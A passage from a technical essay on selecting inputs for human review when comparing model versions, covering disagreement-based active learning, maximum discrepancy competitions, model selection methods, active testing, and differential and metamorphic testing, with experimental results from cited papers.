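Gleave and Irving tried a similar approach with language models and found no benefit. Each member of their ensemble began as a copy of the same pretrained model with a new random final layer, then learned to predict which of two summaries of a Reddit post people preferred. Gleave and Irving selected 4,096 training comparisons from about 93,000 by repeatedly drawing 16 at random and keeping the one on which the members' predictions varied most. Models trained on these were no more accurate than models trained on 4,096 random comparisons.

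To find out why, Gleave and Irving replaced the human labels with labels from a model trained on the full dataset, so they knew the true probability of each label. The correlation between the ensemble's variance and its error was 0.25 with three members and 0.36 with 42, so even the largest ensemble's variance explained only 13% of the variation in error. They suspect that the members were too alike because they all came from one pretrained model. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023), by contrast, different random starting weights were enough to produce a diverse set of reward models. A candidate fine-tuned from its baseline is probably even more similar to it than Gleave and Irving's ensemble members were to one another.

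More recent work suggests that uncertainty may also be the wrong thing to look for. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) collected answers to each prompt from 30 language models and chose two of the answers to compare. They chose each pair using an ensemble of small networks, all built on one frozen language model, that predicted each answer's quality and the uncertainty of that prediction. Another language model, rather than people, judged the pairs. The researchers then used the judged pairs to fine-tune a language model and, separately, to train a reward model. The gains below are on a scale from 0 to 1.

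| Pair chosen for judging | Average gain of the fine-tuned model on four benchmarks | Gain of the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Most uncertain comparison | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality | 0.120 | 0.339 |

Melikidze and colleagues count differences of at least 0.008 on the benchmarks and 0.02 for the reward model as significant. By that standard, choosing the most uncertain comparison was worse than random choice for fine-tuning and no better for the reward model. They argue that two clearly unequal answers give a cleaner training signal than two of similar quality. A rule that looked for pairs with a large gap in quality did well using the same uncertainty estimates, so poor estimates alone cannot explain the failure. Models fine-tuned on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by that rule did better than models fine-tuned on 60,000 random pairs. But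 the experiment only tested ways to choose between answers to a given prompt, so it does not show which prompts deserve human attention.

### Disagreement over ambiguous inputs

Models can also disagree because an input has no clear answer. In Engelson and Dagan's example, the correct probability of one class is 0.51. With enough data, every committee member gives that class the higher probability, so the members agree and no further label is needed. In principle, then, selecting inputs by committee disagreement avoids those that are merely ambiguous. Selecting them by a single model's low confidence does not, because its confidence stays near 50% however much data it has seen.

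A committee may need a great deal of data before its members agree. Suppose a word is a noun 51% of the time and a verb 49% of the time, and the tagger has no other information. Two committee members drawn by Engelson and Dagan's procedure would still disagree about 39% of the time after 1,000 labelled examples, and about 4% of the time after 10,000. Yet learning which tag is more common can raise accuracy on that word by only two percentage points.

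Human preferences make the problem worse, because people often disagree about which of two summaries is better. Gleave and Irving also tested choosing the comparisons the model was least sure about, but this did no better than random choice either. They think the noise in people's choices obscured the uncertainty that more labels could have reduced.

Two versions of a model can give different answers to a borderline input because their probabilities differ slightly. Reviewers may then record a win or a loss even when either answer is acceptable. The team can estimate how often this happens by having two people independently judge some of the disagreements.

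### Sending experts to contested texts

For some purposes, people most need to see the ambiguous inputs. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used disagreement to find gaps in a codebook, the set of written definitions that annotators follow. Two education experts had spent six months developing the codebook for transcripts of mathematics tutoring. It had 29 labels for what a tutor is doing, plus an option for when none of them applied.

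The researchers went back to an early version of the codebook. Six language models from six providers used it to label 6,595 tutor utterances, and the researchers scored each utterance by vote entropy. They picked 120 contested utterances, ten for each of 12 labels, favouring those that brought in new rival labels. Each expert labelled 60 and explained every choice, which took just under three hours. Another language model rewrote the codebook using the experts' labels and explanations.

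He and colleagues also tried having experts edit the language model's proposed revisions or answer its questions about contested cases. To compare the resulting codebooks, they had the six models apply each one to 4,032 other utterances that the experts had already labelled.

| Codebook | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Early version | 53.4% |
| Revised by a language model alone | 53.1% |
| Revised by a language model, with expert edits | 53.7% |
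| Revised from experts' answers to questions (best variant) | 60.5% |
| Revised from 120 labelled and explained cases | 64.9% |
| Experts' own final version | 57.8% |

Three hours of targeted work therefore produced a better codebook for language models than the experts' own six months of revision. But the same experts did the targeted work after that revision, and each estimated that the original project had taken about 300 hours, so newcomers might not have explained the 120 cases as well. He and colleagues also did not ask the experts to label 120 random utterances, so it is hard to know how much of the gain came from choosing contested ones.

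There is better evidence that disagreement marks difficult cases. On 825 utterances with expert labels, the majority vote of three models became less accurate as the models disagreed more. The labels with the most disagreement also improved most under the best revision. Their F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false positives, rose from 0.295 to 0.568, while the score for the labels with the least disagreement rose from 0.660 to 0.727. He and colleagues also found that models from different providers disagreed more than models from the same provider, so they used models from six companies. Two versions of one model would probably have exposed fewer problems in the codebook.

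*When Models Disagree* (Najera, Moon and colleagues, 2026) treats disagreement as a sign that a text supports several readings. Four language models sorted 1,260 public comments on a proposed US rule about which foods shops must stock to accept food-assistance benefits. The models were 93% to 96% accurate on whether a comment supported the rule. But all four agreed on a comment's main argument in only 1.4% of cases when they named it in their own words, and in 29.9% when they had to choose from 17 categories written by experts.

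At these rates, disagreement alone does little to reduce how much people must read. A team that read every comment on which the models did not fully agree would read 1,242 in the first case and 883 in the second. Najera and colleagues therefore distinguish between kinds of disagreement. With the expert categories, the models split between two themes on 49.0% of comments and among three or four on 12.4%, and they differed on support or opposition on 8.7%. A team with little time could start with the 156 comments to which the models assigned three or four different themes. Najera and colleagues warn, though, that a fixed list of categories can hide differences in interpretation without resolving them.

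Najera and colleagues also asked one annotator to label 40 comments, balanced across the kinds of agreement and disagreement, and then to reconsider after seeing the models' labels. The annotator changed the labels on 21 of the 40 comments. Twelve of the changes matched themes that a model had proposed, and nine introduced new ones. As they note, these counts do not show whether the new labels were better.

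The models labelled one comment, from a trainee dietitian in rural Wisconsin, as about access to food or nutrition. The annotator chose food insecurity, a broader theme that none of the models had proposed. If every model misses an argument, people who read only the comments on which the models disagree will find it only by luck.

### Labels for training and labels for judging a change

A label is useful for training a model if it improves the model's later answers, and for judging an update if it shows which version did better on an input users might send. The same inputs often serve both aims, but a label can be useful for one and nearly worthless for the other.

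Suppose 60 of the 300 disagreements in a pool are the same question in slightly different words, and the candidate gets all of them wrong. A few labels may be enough to correct the error in training, but all 60 count as losses when judging the update, because users ask the question that often. A reviewer can save time by checking one and counting it 60 times. Removing the duplicates without counting them would understate the harm.

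Similarity between models weakens a committee, as Gleave and Irving suspected of theirs, because members that are too alike fail to flag the inputs they could learn most from. But similarity also lowers churn, so comparing two versions takes less human review. The poor results with reward-model ensembles therefore don't count against reviewing disagreements to decide which version is better.

A team that wants training data can label the most contested inputs first and stop when the budget runs out. But a win-loss ratio from those inputs alone may be biased, so a team judging an update needs a random sample of the disagreements or weights that correct for uneven sampling.

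After an update, a team may want to train the next candidate on the reviewed disagreements. These can help correct the losses that reviewers found, but they include no faults that both versions share. The team also needs new inputs to judge the next candidate, because the candidate will already have learned from the answers to the old ones.

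## Experiments on choosing which outputs people compare

In their 2012 experiments with spam filters and other models, Sawade and colleagues could compare their selection rule with random selection because they had labels for the whole pool. Later researchers have tested other selection rules in the same way. Many of them work with language models, so they must first decide how to measure the difference between two texts.

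### Measuring the difference between two texts

The simplest measure is exact match, which works for short answers such as a number or a name. For longer texts, a team can count shared words and phrases, as ROUGE and BLEU do, but a good paraphrase can then look very different from the original. An *embedding* reduces this problem. A neural network turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and the distance between two lists measures how much the texts differ. A related measure, BERTScore, matches each word in one text with the closest word in the other. A team can also ask a language model to judge how much two texts differ.

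The amount of computation required limits the choice of how to measure disagreement. In *Sample-Efficient Human Evaluation of Large Language Models via Maximum Discrepancy Competition*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2024) compared eight language models on 30,000 prompts for each of four kinds of task. Eight models form 28 pairs, so each kind of task required 840,000 comparisons. With embeddings, a network has to process each of the 240,000 responses only once, and comparing them then takes simple arithmetic, whereas a judging model would have to read all 840,000 pairs.

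Embeddings can miss important differences. Two contract summaries that differ only in a date will probably have almost identical embeddings, while two harmless poems on the same subject may be far apart. A team can tell a judging model to look for changed facts and ignore wording, but the judge may overlook errors it would make itself.

For writing tasks, Feng and colleagues chose prompts in three separate ways, using embeddings, BERTScore, and GPT-4 as a judge. The resulting rankings of the eight models were almost the same, though BERTScore swapped first and second place and GPT-4 swapped fourth and fifth. However, different prompts can produce the same ranking while exposing different faults.

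### Reviewing one example of each kind of difference

*Label-Efficient Model Selection for Text Generation* (Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues, 2024) introduced DiffUse, a five-step method for finding a varied set of differences between model outputs.

1. Run both models on every input in the pool.
2. Turn each output into an embedding.
3. For each input, subtract one model's embedding from the other's.
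4. Group similar results into clusters, with as many clusters as there are reviews in the budget.
5. From each cluster, send reviewers the input closest to the centre.

The method chooses the model that wins more of these reviews. Subtracting the embeddings preserves both the kind and the size of the difference. If a candidate adds the same warning to answers on many topics, those answers should in principle fall into one cluster, so a reviewer can read one example instead of dozens. When the researchers clustered the inputs instead of the differences, the method did not reliably beat random choice.

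The DiffUse experiments used six sets of questions and summaries, with stored outputs from 37 language models, which form 666 pairs. Automatic measures that compare each output with a reference answer replaced human reviewers. In one version, the method started with five clusters and kept splitting them to get more examples. It stopped when one model's lead would have been unlikely if the two were equally good, or when it reached 200 reviews. Each cell in the table gives the figure for DiffUse, then the figure for random choice.

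| Dataset | Average reviews | Right model | Wrong model | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | 29 / 119 | 90% / 43% | 4.2% / 0.7% | 6% / 56% |
| Natural Questions, with source text | 85 / 161 | 63% / 22% | 0.9% / 0.2% | 36% / 78% |
| QuAC (questions within a dialogue) | 87 / 129 | 58% / 36% | 7.8% / 4.4% | 34% / 60% |
| CNN/DailyMail (news summaries) | 16 / 22 | 87% / 80% | 12.0% / 16.8% | 2% / 3% |
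| XSum (news summaries) | 44 / 59 | 79% / 72% | 6.9% / 6.1% | 14% / 22% |
| Natural Questions, without source text | 189 / 192 | 6% / 4% | 0.2% / 0.1% | 93% / 96% |

The saving of about 75% that the researchers report comes from NarrativeQA. On the last dataset, most pairs of models were so close that neither method could tell which was better within 200 reviews, and DiffUse saved almost no reviews.

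DiffUse also chose the wrong model more often than random selection of outputs did on five of the six datasets, partly because it reached a decision on many close pairs of models that random selection left undecided. These mistakes usually mattered little because the two models performed similarly. On NarrativeQA, the two models' shares of wins differed by 31 percentage points on average, but by only six in the pairs that DiffUse got wrong. However, the stopping rule cannot guarantee an error rate because it assumes a random sample, which DiffUse does not draw.

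The sample is also biased, which partly explains why the method works. Most pairs of outputs differ only slightly, and often more than half of them fall into a single cluster, which gets one review however many inputs it contains. Most reviews therefore go to larger differences, where the better model wins more often. This makes the better model easier to identify by exaggerating its lead, but if the candidate is better overall, people will tend to see too few of its regressions. A team could weight each review by the size of its cluster, but one review might then determine more than half of the result.

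Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also compared different prompts for the same model, which resembles a model update more than comparing two unrelated models does. Each of the 37 models had answered every dataset with three different sets of worked examples in its prompt, giving 111 pairs per dataset. DiffUse again needed far fewer labels than random selection to find the better prompt.

### Reviewing the largest differences

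DiffUse did better when it clustered the differences between outputs than when it took the largest ones. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues attribute this to outliers and a lack of variety among the largest differences. Other researchers do choose the largest differences, using a method called the *maximum discrepancy competition*. They find the inputs on which two models differ most, and people judge which output is better. If two outputs differ greatly, there is a good chance that at least one model has made a mistake. The method grew out of vision research, where Wang and Simoncelli proposed a version in 2008.

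Feng and colleagues adapted the method to language models. For each pair of models, their procedure chooses the prompt with the lowest value of

similarity of the two responses + λ × similarity of the prompt to those already chosen

and repeats this until it has ten prompts. The number λ controls how much weight variety gets. Without the second term, four of the ten writing prompts chosen for one comparison were about poetry. For each kind of task, 13 postgraduate volunteers judged 280 pairs of responses, picking the better one or declaring a tie. The researchers turned the results into a ranking with the Elo system used in chess.

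The researchers could check the ranking against known answers only for mathematics, because those prompts were based on GSM8K, a set of school problems. Among the seven models tested, the ranking from the largest differences matched the order of accuracy on GSM8K except that it swapped the last two models, which had solved 13.5% and 11.3% of the problems. A ranking from random prompts put the second-best model fifth. The researchers report only one ranking for each method, so luck may explain some of the gap.

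For writing, the method mostly chose open-ended prompts, such as requests for a short story. Two good stories can be completely different, so in many of these cases the volunteers were probably reviewing differences that were not faults. They tended to prefer longer, more detailed responses.

Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, applied the same idea to ten reward models. These give each response a numerical score, so no one has to measure the difference between texts. The researchers collected five responses to each of 1,000 prompts and rescaled every model's scores to run from 0 to 1. For two responses a and b to the same prompt, the discrepancy between reward models R and S is

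|[R(a) − R(b)] − [S(a) − S(b)]|

The language model Claude Sonnet 4 judged the ten largest discrepancies for each pair of reward models. This took 450 judgments, instead of the 10,000 needed to compare every pair of responses. In a sample of 200 cases, Claude agreed with the majority of three human researchers 94.5% of the time.

Two models can have a large discrepancy and still prefer the same response. If R favours response a by 0.9 and S favours it by 0.1, for example, the discrepancy is 0.8. The procedure therefore credits a model with a win only if that model agrees with the judge and the other does not.

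The ranking stayed nearly the same over five runs with different prompts, while random selection gave less stable results. But nobody labelled all 10,000 pairs of responses, so the experiment cannot show whether the stable ranking was correct. A rule that always picks extreme cases could produce the same wrong ranking every time. One model that did well on an established benchmark came last, which Luo and colleagues take as a sign that the benchmark overstates how well the model handles new prompts. It could also mean that the model does badly only in extreme cases.

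Depending on the model, agreement with the judge ranged from 24.9% to 91.6% of the selected cases. The average was 50%, as expected if nearly every case gives one model a win and the other a loss. The worst model lost about three quarters of its disputes, but this is weak evidence of how often it is wrong on ordinary prompts.

### Comparing the baseline with itself

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can answer the same prompt differently each time. If a team compares one answer from the baseline with one from the candidate, it will find differences even if the update changed nothing.

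The team can measure this variation by running the baseline twice on the whole pool. It can then set a threshold that the differences between the two runs rarely exceed, and review only the candidate's outputs that differ from the baseline's by more than the threshold. Suppose the pool has 10,000 inputs and the baseline's two answers differ by more than the threshold on 1% of them. If the update changed nothing, about 100 of the candidate's outputs should also exceed the threshold. If 400 do, the update has probably changed the model's behaviour, although the team cannot tell which of the 400 would have exceeded the threshold anyway. A higher threshold leaves fewer chance differences to review but misses more small changes.

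A single distance threshold works badly for a mixed pool of prompts. Two stories from the same model may be far apart, while two answers about the date of a contract should be almost identical. A threshold high enough to allow for the usual variation in stories would not flag a changed date. The team can instead sample the baseline several times on each prompt and check how the candidate's distance from those answers compares with their distances from each other. Five baseline answers give ten pairwise distances for this comparison.

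Updates can also make a model more or less consistent. The table shows how often two randomly drawn answers to the same yes-or-no question would differ.

| Baseline answers yes | Candidate answers yes | Baseline differs from itself | Candidate differs from itself | Versions differ from each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| 90% | 70% | 18% | 42% | 34% |
| 90% | 100% | 18% | 0% | 10% |

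In the last row, the candidate has changed, yet its answers differ from the baseline's less often than the baseline's differ from one another. To correct for this, the team can sample both versions twice and calculate

excess difference = rate at which the versions differ − average rate at which each differs from itself

The excess is 0, 4 and 1 percentage points in the three rows. For yes-or-no answers, it equals the square of the change in the probability of a yes, so it is zero only if that probability hasn't changed. Statisticians use the same subtraction with distances between vectors, so it also works for embeddings. But small changes produce very small excesses, and detecting one on a single prompt may take hundreds of answers. It is more practical to add up the excess over each group of similar prompts and review the groups where it is largest.

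A team can avoid most random variation in the answers by making each model always choose its most probable next word. But if the product samples its words at random, the team would then be comparing answers that users may rarely see.

### Choosing among many models

A team may have dozens of models to choose from. Okanovic, Kirsch and colleagues (2024), in *All models are wrong, some are useful*, developed MODEL SELECTOR to find the most accurate classifier in such a collection. It keeps an estimate of how likely each model is to be the best, starting with equal probabilities. At each step, it calculates how much a label for each remaining input would be expected to reduce the uncertainty about which model is best, and requests the label that would reduce it most. Models that got the input right then gain probability relative to those that got it wrong, by a factor of

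(1 − ε) ÷ ε

where ε is the assumed error rate of the best model. When the budget runs out, the method picks the model with the highest accuracy on the labelled inputs.

If ε is 0.1, each time one model is right and another is wrong, the odds that the first is the best model rather than the second increase ninefold. The researchers found that this often put too much weight on a few labels, so they used larger values of ε. To choose ε without collecting labels, they created provisional ones from the models' predictions, often by majority vote, and kept the value that worked best on those.

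The experiments on MODEL SELECTOR covered 18 collections of image or text classifiers, with more than 1,500 models in total. The widely quoted 94.15% saving in labels is the largest for any collection. It compares MODEL SELECTOR with the best competing method for that collection when the aim was to find the best model in every simulated run. On ImageNet, MODEL SELECTOR needed 69% fewer labels than the best competitor and 74% fewer than random choice.

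The saving was often smaller when a nearly best model was good enough. On SST-2, a sentiment task, the method needed 93% fewer labels than its best competitor to find a model within 0.1 percentage points of the best, but only 8% fewer to find one within 1 point. For the 1-point target, it needed more labels than the best competitor on three datasets: 24% more on Drift, 12% more on QQP, a text dataset, and 6% more on one version of ImageNet. The Drift models were trained on very different data, and the procedure set ε to 0.5. At that value the factor above equals 1, so labels no longer affect which input comes next, and the method behaves like random choice.

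Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations*, extended the approach to language models with a method called Select-LLM. The next input is the one with the lowest value of

Σ P(j) × P(k) × similarity(output of j, output of k)

where the sum runs over all pairs of models, and P(j) is the current probability that model j is the best. The method therefore looks for inputs on which the leading models give different outputs. It measures similarity in the same way as it scores outputs against the reference answer, for example by exact match for short answers or ROUGE for summaries.

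Across 23 datasets and 156 models, Select-LLM needed 14.9% to 81.8% fewer labels than the best competing method to find the best model in every run. On 17 datasets, that method was a simple rule that picks the inputs on which the models agree least. The rule did better than Select-LLM on six datasets, but only within the first 16% of the budget.

Stopping early could mean choosing a much worse model. On GSM8K, at the budget where Select-LLM found the best model in 70% of runs, it chose a model that scored at least 14.4% below the best in one run in 20. With random selection and the same budget, the corresponding gap was 2.4%. This result was not typical, since Select-LLM had the smallest such gap in 64 of 92 comparisons, but a team with a small budget would not know in advance whether its task was an exception.

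These methods gain much of their advantage from having many models to compare. With only two classifiers, MODEL SELECTOR assigns no value to inputs on which they agree and the same value to all the others, so it cannot rank the disagreements. With two language models, Select-LLM always picks the input with the least similar outputs, regardless of earlier labels, which is the maximum discrepancy rule without its variety term. The large savings therefore do not show how much these methods would help a team compare a baseline with one candidate.

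### Choosing outputs for people to score

The experiments with DiffUse, MODEL SELECTOR and Select-LLM used reference answers in place of human reviewers. Zouhar, Cui and Sachan (2025), in *How to Select Datapoints for Efficient Human Evaluation of NLG Models?*, used existing human scores instead. Their data included translations between nine pairs of languages from a 2023 competition, and summaries of 100 texts by 17 models. They judged each rule for choosing inputs by how closely the model ranking on the chosen inputs matched the ranking on the full set. The table shows how many inputs each rule needed, as a share of the number random choice needed for an equally good ranking.

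| Inputs that the rule favours | Translations | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic scores are lowest on average | 85% | 74% |
| Automatic scores vary most between models | 81% | 83% |
| Automatic scores rank the models as they do on the full set | 71% | 71% |
| Outputs differ most in meaning | 77% | 89% |
| Inputs are difficult and separate strong models from weak ones | 87% | 99.5% |

The best rule Zouhar and colleagues tested saved about 30%, much less than the largest savings in the other experiments. The figures are not directly comparable, because they ranked whole groups of models instead of only finding the best one. They also used human scores, which are noisier than a fixed reference answer. A team that plans to use human reviewers should probably expect a saving closer to 30% than to 94%.

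Even this saving may shrink, because some inputs take longer to review. In one set of translations, the shortest took less than ten seconds to review and the longest more than three minutes. The inputs with the lowest automatic scores also tended to take longer, so Zouhar and colleagues advise against choosing by difficulty alone. If the budget is in hours, a team should divide each input's expected value by the time it will take to review.

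The first three rules also need a good automatic measure of quality. With BLEU and another measure that counts matching text, they did no better than random selection, and sometimes worse. The fourth rule needs only the outputs, so Zouhar and colleagues recommend it when no reliable measure is available.

They also warn that an automatic measure can hide faults from reviewers. If a candidate starts to drop the word "not" from some translations and the measure barely penalizes this, the candidate's scores on those inputs stay close to the baseline's. A rule that selects inputs with large score differences then leaves them out, and reviewers who always rely on that rule will not learn that the measure has this weakness.

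### Estimating one model's error

These methods all choose inputs to compare models. *Active testing* chooses inputs to estimate how often a single model is wrong. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, start from the principle that a team should label an input more often if the model is likely to have a high loss on it. Since the team does not know the right answer, it uses a second model, the *surrogate*, to estimate the probability of each possible answer. When the aim is to measure accuracy, the chance of selecting an input is proportional to

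1 − the surrogate's probability for the answer that the tested model gave

If the surrogate gives that answer a probability of 95%, the value is 0.05. If it gives 40%, the value is 0.6, so the team is 12 times as likely to label the input. Each labelled loss then gets an importance weight to correct for the uneven sampling. For the input drawn at step m, out of M draws from a pool of N, the weight is

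v = 1 + (N − M) ÷ (N − m) × [1 ÷ ((N − m + 1) × q) − 1]

where q is the probability with which the team drew it. If all remaining inputs were equally likely, q is 1 ÷ (N − m + 1) and the weight is exactly 1. If the team has a budget of 300 labels for a pool of 10,000 and the first input was ten times as likely as average, its weight is about 0.13.

Unlike the comparison methods, active testing may select an input on which baseline and candidate agree, if the surrogate's predictions suggest their answer may be wrong. Kossen and colleagues recommend a surrogate that makes different mistakes from the tested model, such as another type of model. If a team used the baseline as the surrogate for its own candidate, active testing would rarely select inputs on which both versions are confidently wrong. The weights would still correct the average over many samples, but any one estimate could be far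 too low.

For language models, the surrogate can require fairly little compute. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* reports good results with a surrogate that is smaller than the tested model, learns the task from examples in its prompt, and needs no updates as new labels arrive. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* uses surrogates to group questions by how much their answers vary in meaning, then assigns more labels to the groups where scores are likely to vary most. The mean squared error of the estimate was up to 28% lower than with random sampling.

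### Picking the better version without finding its faults

Most of these experiments compared models built separately by different developers. Large differences between such models are easy to find, whereas a candidate usually keeps most of its baseline's behaviour. The 2012 spam filters, trained on mail from different periods, and the prompt variants in the DiffUse experiment are closer to successive versions. But neither experiment shows how well these methods work after a small update to a large language model.

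The experiments also measured success by whether a method picked the best model or ranked the models correctly. A method can do either without finding any serious faults. Suppose a candidate model and another version disagree on 3,000 inputs. The candidate's answer is better on two thirds of them, but it gives dangerous advice on ten of the rest. A random sample of 50 disagreements has about a 99% chance of showing that the candidate is better, but only about a 15% chance of including any of the dangerous answers. Durmazkeser and colleagues acknowledge that limited evaluation may lead a team to select a model that fails in ways nobody measured.

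DiffUse might find such faults more often than random choice if the dangerous answers differed enough from the baseline's to form their own cluster. Choosing the largest differences might also help if the baseline refused to answer and the candidate gave detailed instructions. But a single wrong dose in an otherwise identical answer would be hard for either method to find. To measure this, researchers would have to plant rare faults in a candidate and count how many each method sends to reviewers, which none of these experiments did.

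## Differential testing of programs and of models

Software testers had too few known correct answers long before anyone compared language models. A computer can run a program on millions of inputs overnight, but checking the results requires knowing what the program should have produced each time. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues call the difficulty of telling correct behaviour from incorrect the "test oracle problem". An *oracle* is anything that can tell the two apart, such as a list of correct answers. Without an automatic oracle, a person has to judge each output.

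Testers can detect a few faults without an oracle, since a crash is never the right result. But most wrong results look much like right ones. A regression test can check that a new version reproduces the old version's output, but McKeeman (1998) points out in *Differential Testing for Software* that this check is useless unless someone knows the old output was correct.

Engineers at the computer maker DIGITAL, where McKeeman worked, gave the same input to several programs that did the same job. If one program produced a different result, that indicated a possible bug. The engineers could compare results without knowing the correct answer, so people had to examine only the differences. McKeeman called this *differential testing*.

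### One compiler example

A compiler translates source code into instructions that a computer can run. Compilers for the language C all have to follow the same written standard, so the engineers could test one against another. McKeeman's list of bugs includes this expression, for which a compiler gave the wrong answer:

x != 0 ? x/x : 1

It means "if x is not zero, divide x by itself; otherwise use 1". For any whole number x, the result should be 1.

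Anyone can work that out when the expression stands alone, but not when it is buried in hundreds of lines of random code. The engineers' system found and isolated such faults in six steps.

1. A generator writes a random C program that prints its variables at the end.
2. Each compiler translates the program, and the system runs the results.
3. If the printed values all match, the system discards the program. If they differ, it keeps the program.
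4. The system reruns the program with extra checks on each arithmetic operation, and discards it if it breaks a rule of the C standard.
5. The system tries to shorten the program, for example by deleting a statement or changing a constant to 1. It keeps each change that preserves the fault.
6. A person reads what is left and decides whether it shows a real bug.

The fourth step prevents false alarms. The C standard does not define the result of some operations, such as shifting a number by more bits than it contains, so two compilers can give different results without either being wrong. The engineers also printed only a few digits of each decimal number so that rounding differences would not count. The fifth step often took 10,000 or more compilations and typically cut a program of 500 to 600 lines to a few lines.

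Differential testing exposed new compiler bugs every day DIGITAL used it. Most were in the compilers used for comparison, but a significant number were in DIGITAL's own. The method was unpopular with developers, who already had more bug reports than they could handle, and it kept finding the same bug until someone fixed it. McKeeman therefore recommends the method mainly for software with few known errors.

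McKeeman also suggests comparing an old compiler with its replacement, which is closer to comparing a baseline model with a candidate. The comparison flags every changed result, whether or not the change is correct, and misses any fault the replacement inherits. Compilers from different suppliers are less likely to have the same fault, though even independently written programs sometimes fail on the same inputs.

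By 2019, hundreds of teams at Google were using differential testing to compare old and new versions of their systems. *Perception and Practices of Differential Testing* (Gulzar, Zhu and Han, 2019) surveyed 117 engineers there, 58% of whom rated the method's usefulness at eight or more out of ten. But 49 of the engineers found the output hard to understand, and some complained that a person always had to separate good differences from bad ones. A change that affects every output can also hide a real bug among intended differences. When one team compared a program with an identical copy, the test reported a significant regression.

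### Generating inputs that make two versions differ

McKeeman's generator created its own inputs, whereas a team that reviews disagreements usually takes inputs from a pool of user requests. The pool shows what users typically send, but it may contain no input that triggers a rare fault. If two versions nearly always agree, the team may find more disagreements by searching for inputs that cause them.

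*Fuzzing*, a common search method, randomly alters existing inputs, keeps those that make the system behave in new ways, and alters them again. *TensorFuzz* (Odena and Goodfellow, 2018) applied this to neural networks, partly to find inputs on which a network disagreed with its *quantized* version, a copy that stores its numbers less precisely to save computation. Later tools for *regression fuzzing*, such as DRFuzz, search for inputs on which an original model and its update give different outputs.

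Altering existing images limits the search to variations on them. *DiffGAN* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2024) instead used a network that creates realistic images from lists of numbers. It repeatedly changed those lists, favouring images on which two classifiers differed strongly and that were unlike those already found. On eight pairs of classifiers, it found four times as many disagreements as DRFuzz with the same testing budget. However, the study was about choosing between separately developed models of similar accuracy, so the gain may differ for successive versions.

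Images designed to fool a single network are much less useful for this purpose. Aghababaeyan and colleagues cite an experiment with handwritten digits in which only 18 of 10,000 such images made the models disagree. On the rest, the models gave the same answer, whether or not it was correct.

Generated inputs create more work for reviewers, who must first decide whether an input makes sense. For example, if an image does not clearly show any digit, neither classifier's answer is a fault. Nobody knows how often users would send similar inputs, so a team cannot use the importance weights described earlier to correct for the uneven sampling. If the candidate loses on ten generated inputs, the team has ten faults to investigate, but this does not show that the candidate is worse for users.

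### Writing tests for a particular code change

Developers who change ordinary software know which lines they altered, so they can aim tests at those lines. *DiffTestGen* (Hu, Cadar and Pradel, 2026) uses a language model to write tests for pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared codebase. The model receives the altered code and instructions for reaching it through functions that users can call. It writes about 20 tests, which DiffTestGen runs on the old and new versions. If a test fails to run, the model gets the error message and up to five attempts to fix the test.

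DiffTestGen then measures what share of the changed lines the tests have run, counting lines from both versions:

union coverage = changed lines run in the old and new versions ÷ all changed lines in the old and new versions

Counting only lines in the new version would miss those that the developer deleted. If some changed lines have not run, the model receives the code with those lines marked, along with an earlier test that came close to running them, and writes more tests. The process stops when every changed line has run or a round brings no improvement.

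DiffTestGen reports a difference if the two versions' outputs differ, if only one version produces an error, or if the two produce different types of error. It removes incidental details such as timestamps, repeats each test on both versions, and discards the test if either result changes.

Hu and colleagues tested DiffTestGen on 463 pull requests from four Python projects and found differences in 78.2% of them. They also ran an earlier tool, Testora, on 439 of the pull requests. DiffTestGen found differences in 350 of those and Testora in 251. Letting Testora write 100 tests per change instead of 20 raised its total only to 277, so the number of tests explains little of the gap. In one case, one new line in the machine-learning library Keras changed the output, but every Testora test failed because it tried to load the function from the wrong place.

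Most of these differences were probably intended, since developers change code to change what it does. To look for regressions, Hu and colleagues took the 70 pull requests in which only DiffTestGen had found differences and sampled up to five tests from each. A language model compared each difference with the developer's description of the change and flagged seven pull requests as regressions. The researchers checked these by hand and found five real bugs and two false alarms. Developers had already found and fixed two of the five bugs.

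The language model flagged seven of the 70 pull requests, and five of those seven contained a regression. Without the written descriptions, a reviewer would have had to examine all 70 to find those five. Hu and colleagues do not report manually checking the other 63, so the model may have missed regressions there.

### Tests that need no second version

A *transformation test*, which software testers call a *metamorphic test*, compares a program's outputs on two related inputs. The tester changes an input in a way that should change the output predictably or not at all. For example, a program that squares numbers should give the same result for 7 and −7. If it doesn't, the tester can tell that at least one result is wrong without knowing what 7 squared is.

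A transformation test compares one version's decisions on an input and an altered copy, so it can reveal a fault that two versions share. Suppose both versions of a lending model refuse an application but approve a copy that differs only in the applicant's first name. The versions agree on both inputs, so someone reviewing disagreements would see neither. Comparing either version's two decisions shows that it treated the same finances differently. But if both versions wrongly refuse both applications, the transformation test also misses the error.

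In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) collected 191 such rules from earlier research and tried 36 of them on GPT-4 and two other language models. One task was to decide whether one statement follows from another. GPT-4 correctly answered that it was unclear whether a man was performing, but when given a paraphrase of the text, it answered that he was.

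Of 561,267 tests, 18% raised an alarm. The researchers examined 967 alarms by hand and judged 62% to be real faults. They sampled up to three from each combination of model, task and transformation, so the rate across all alarms may differ. *LLMORPH* (2026), which describes the testing tool, reports that the share of false alarms ranged from 0% to 70% depending on the transformation and task.

The most common cause of false alarms was the transformation. In one test, a rule for adding spelling mistakes turned "capital" into "apitpul", which could reasonably change the answer. Other false alarms came from comparing the outputs. The tool sometimes treated two ways of saying that an answer was unknown as different answers. It also treated "son" and "successor" as conflicting answers to how Charles II was related to Charles I, although both are correct.

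Cho and colleagues also had reference answers for the original inputs. The table, calculated from their rounded figures, shows how these answers relate to the alarms.

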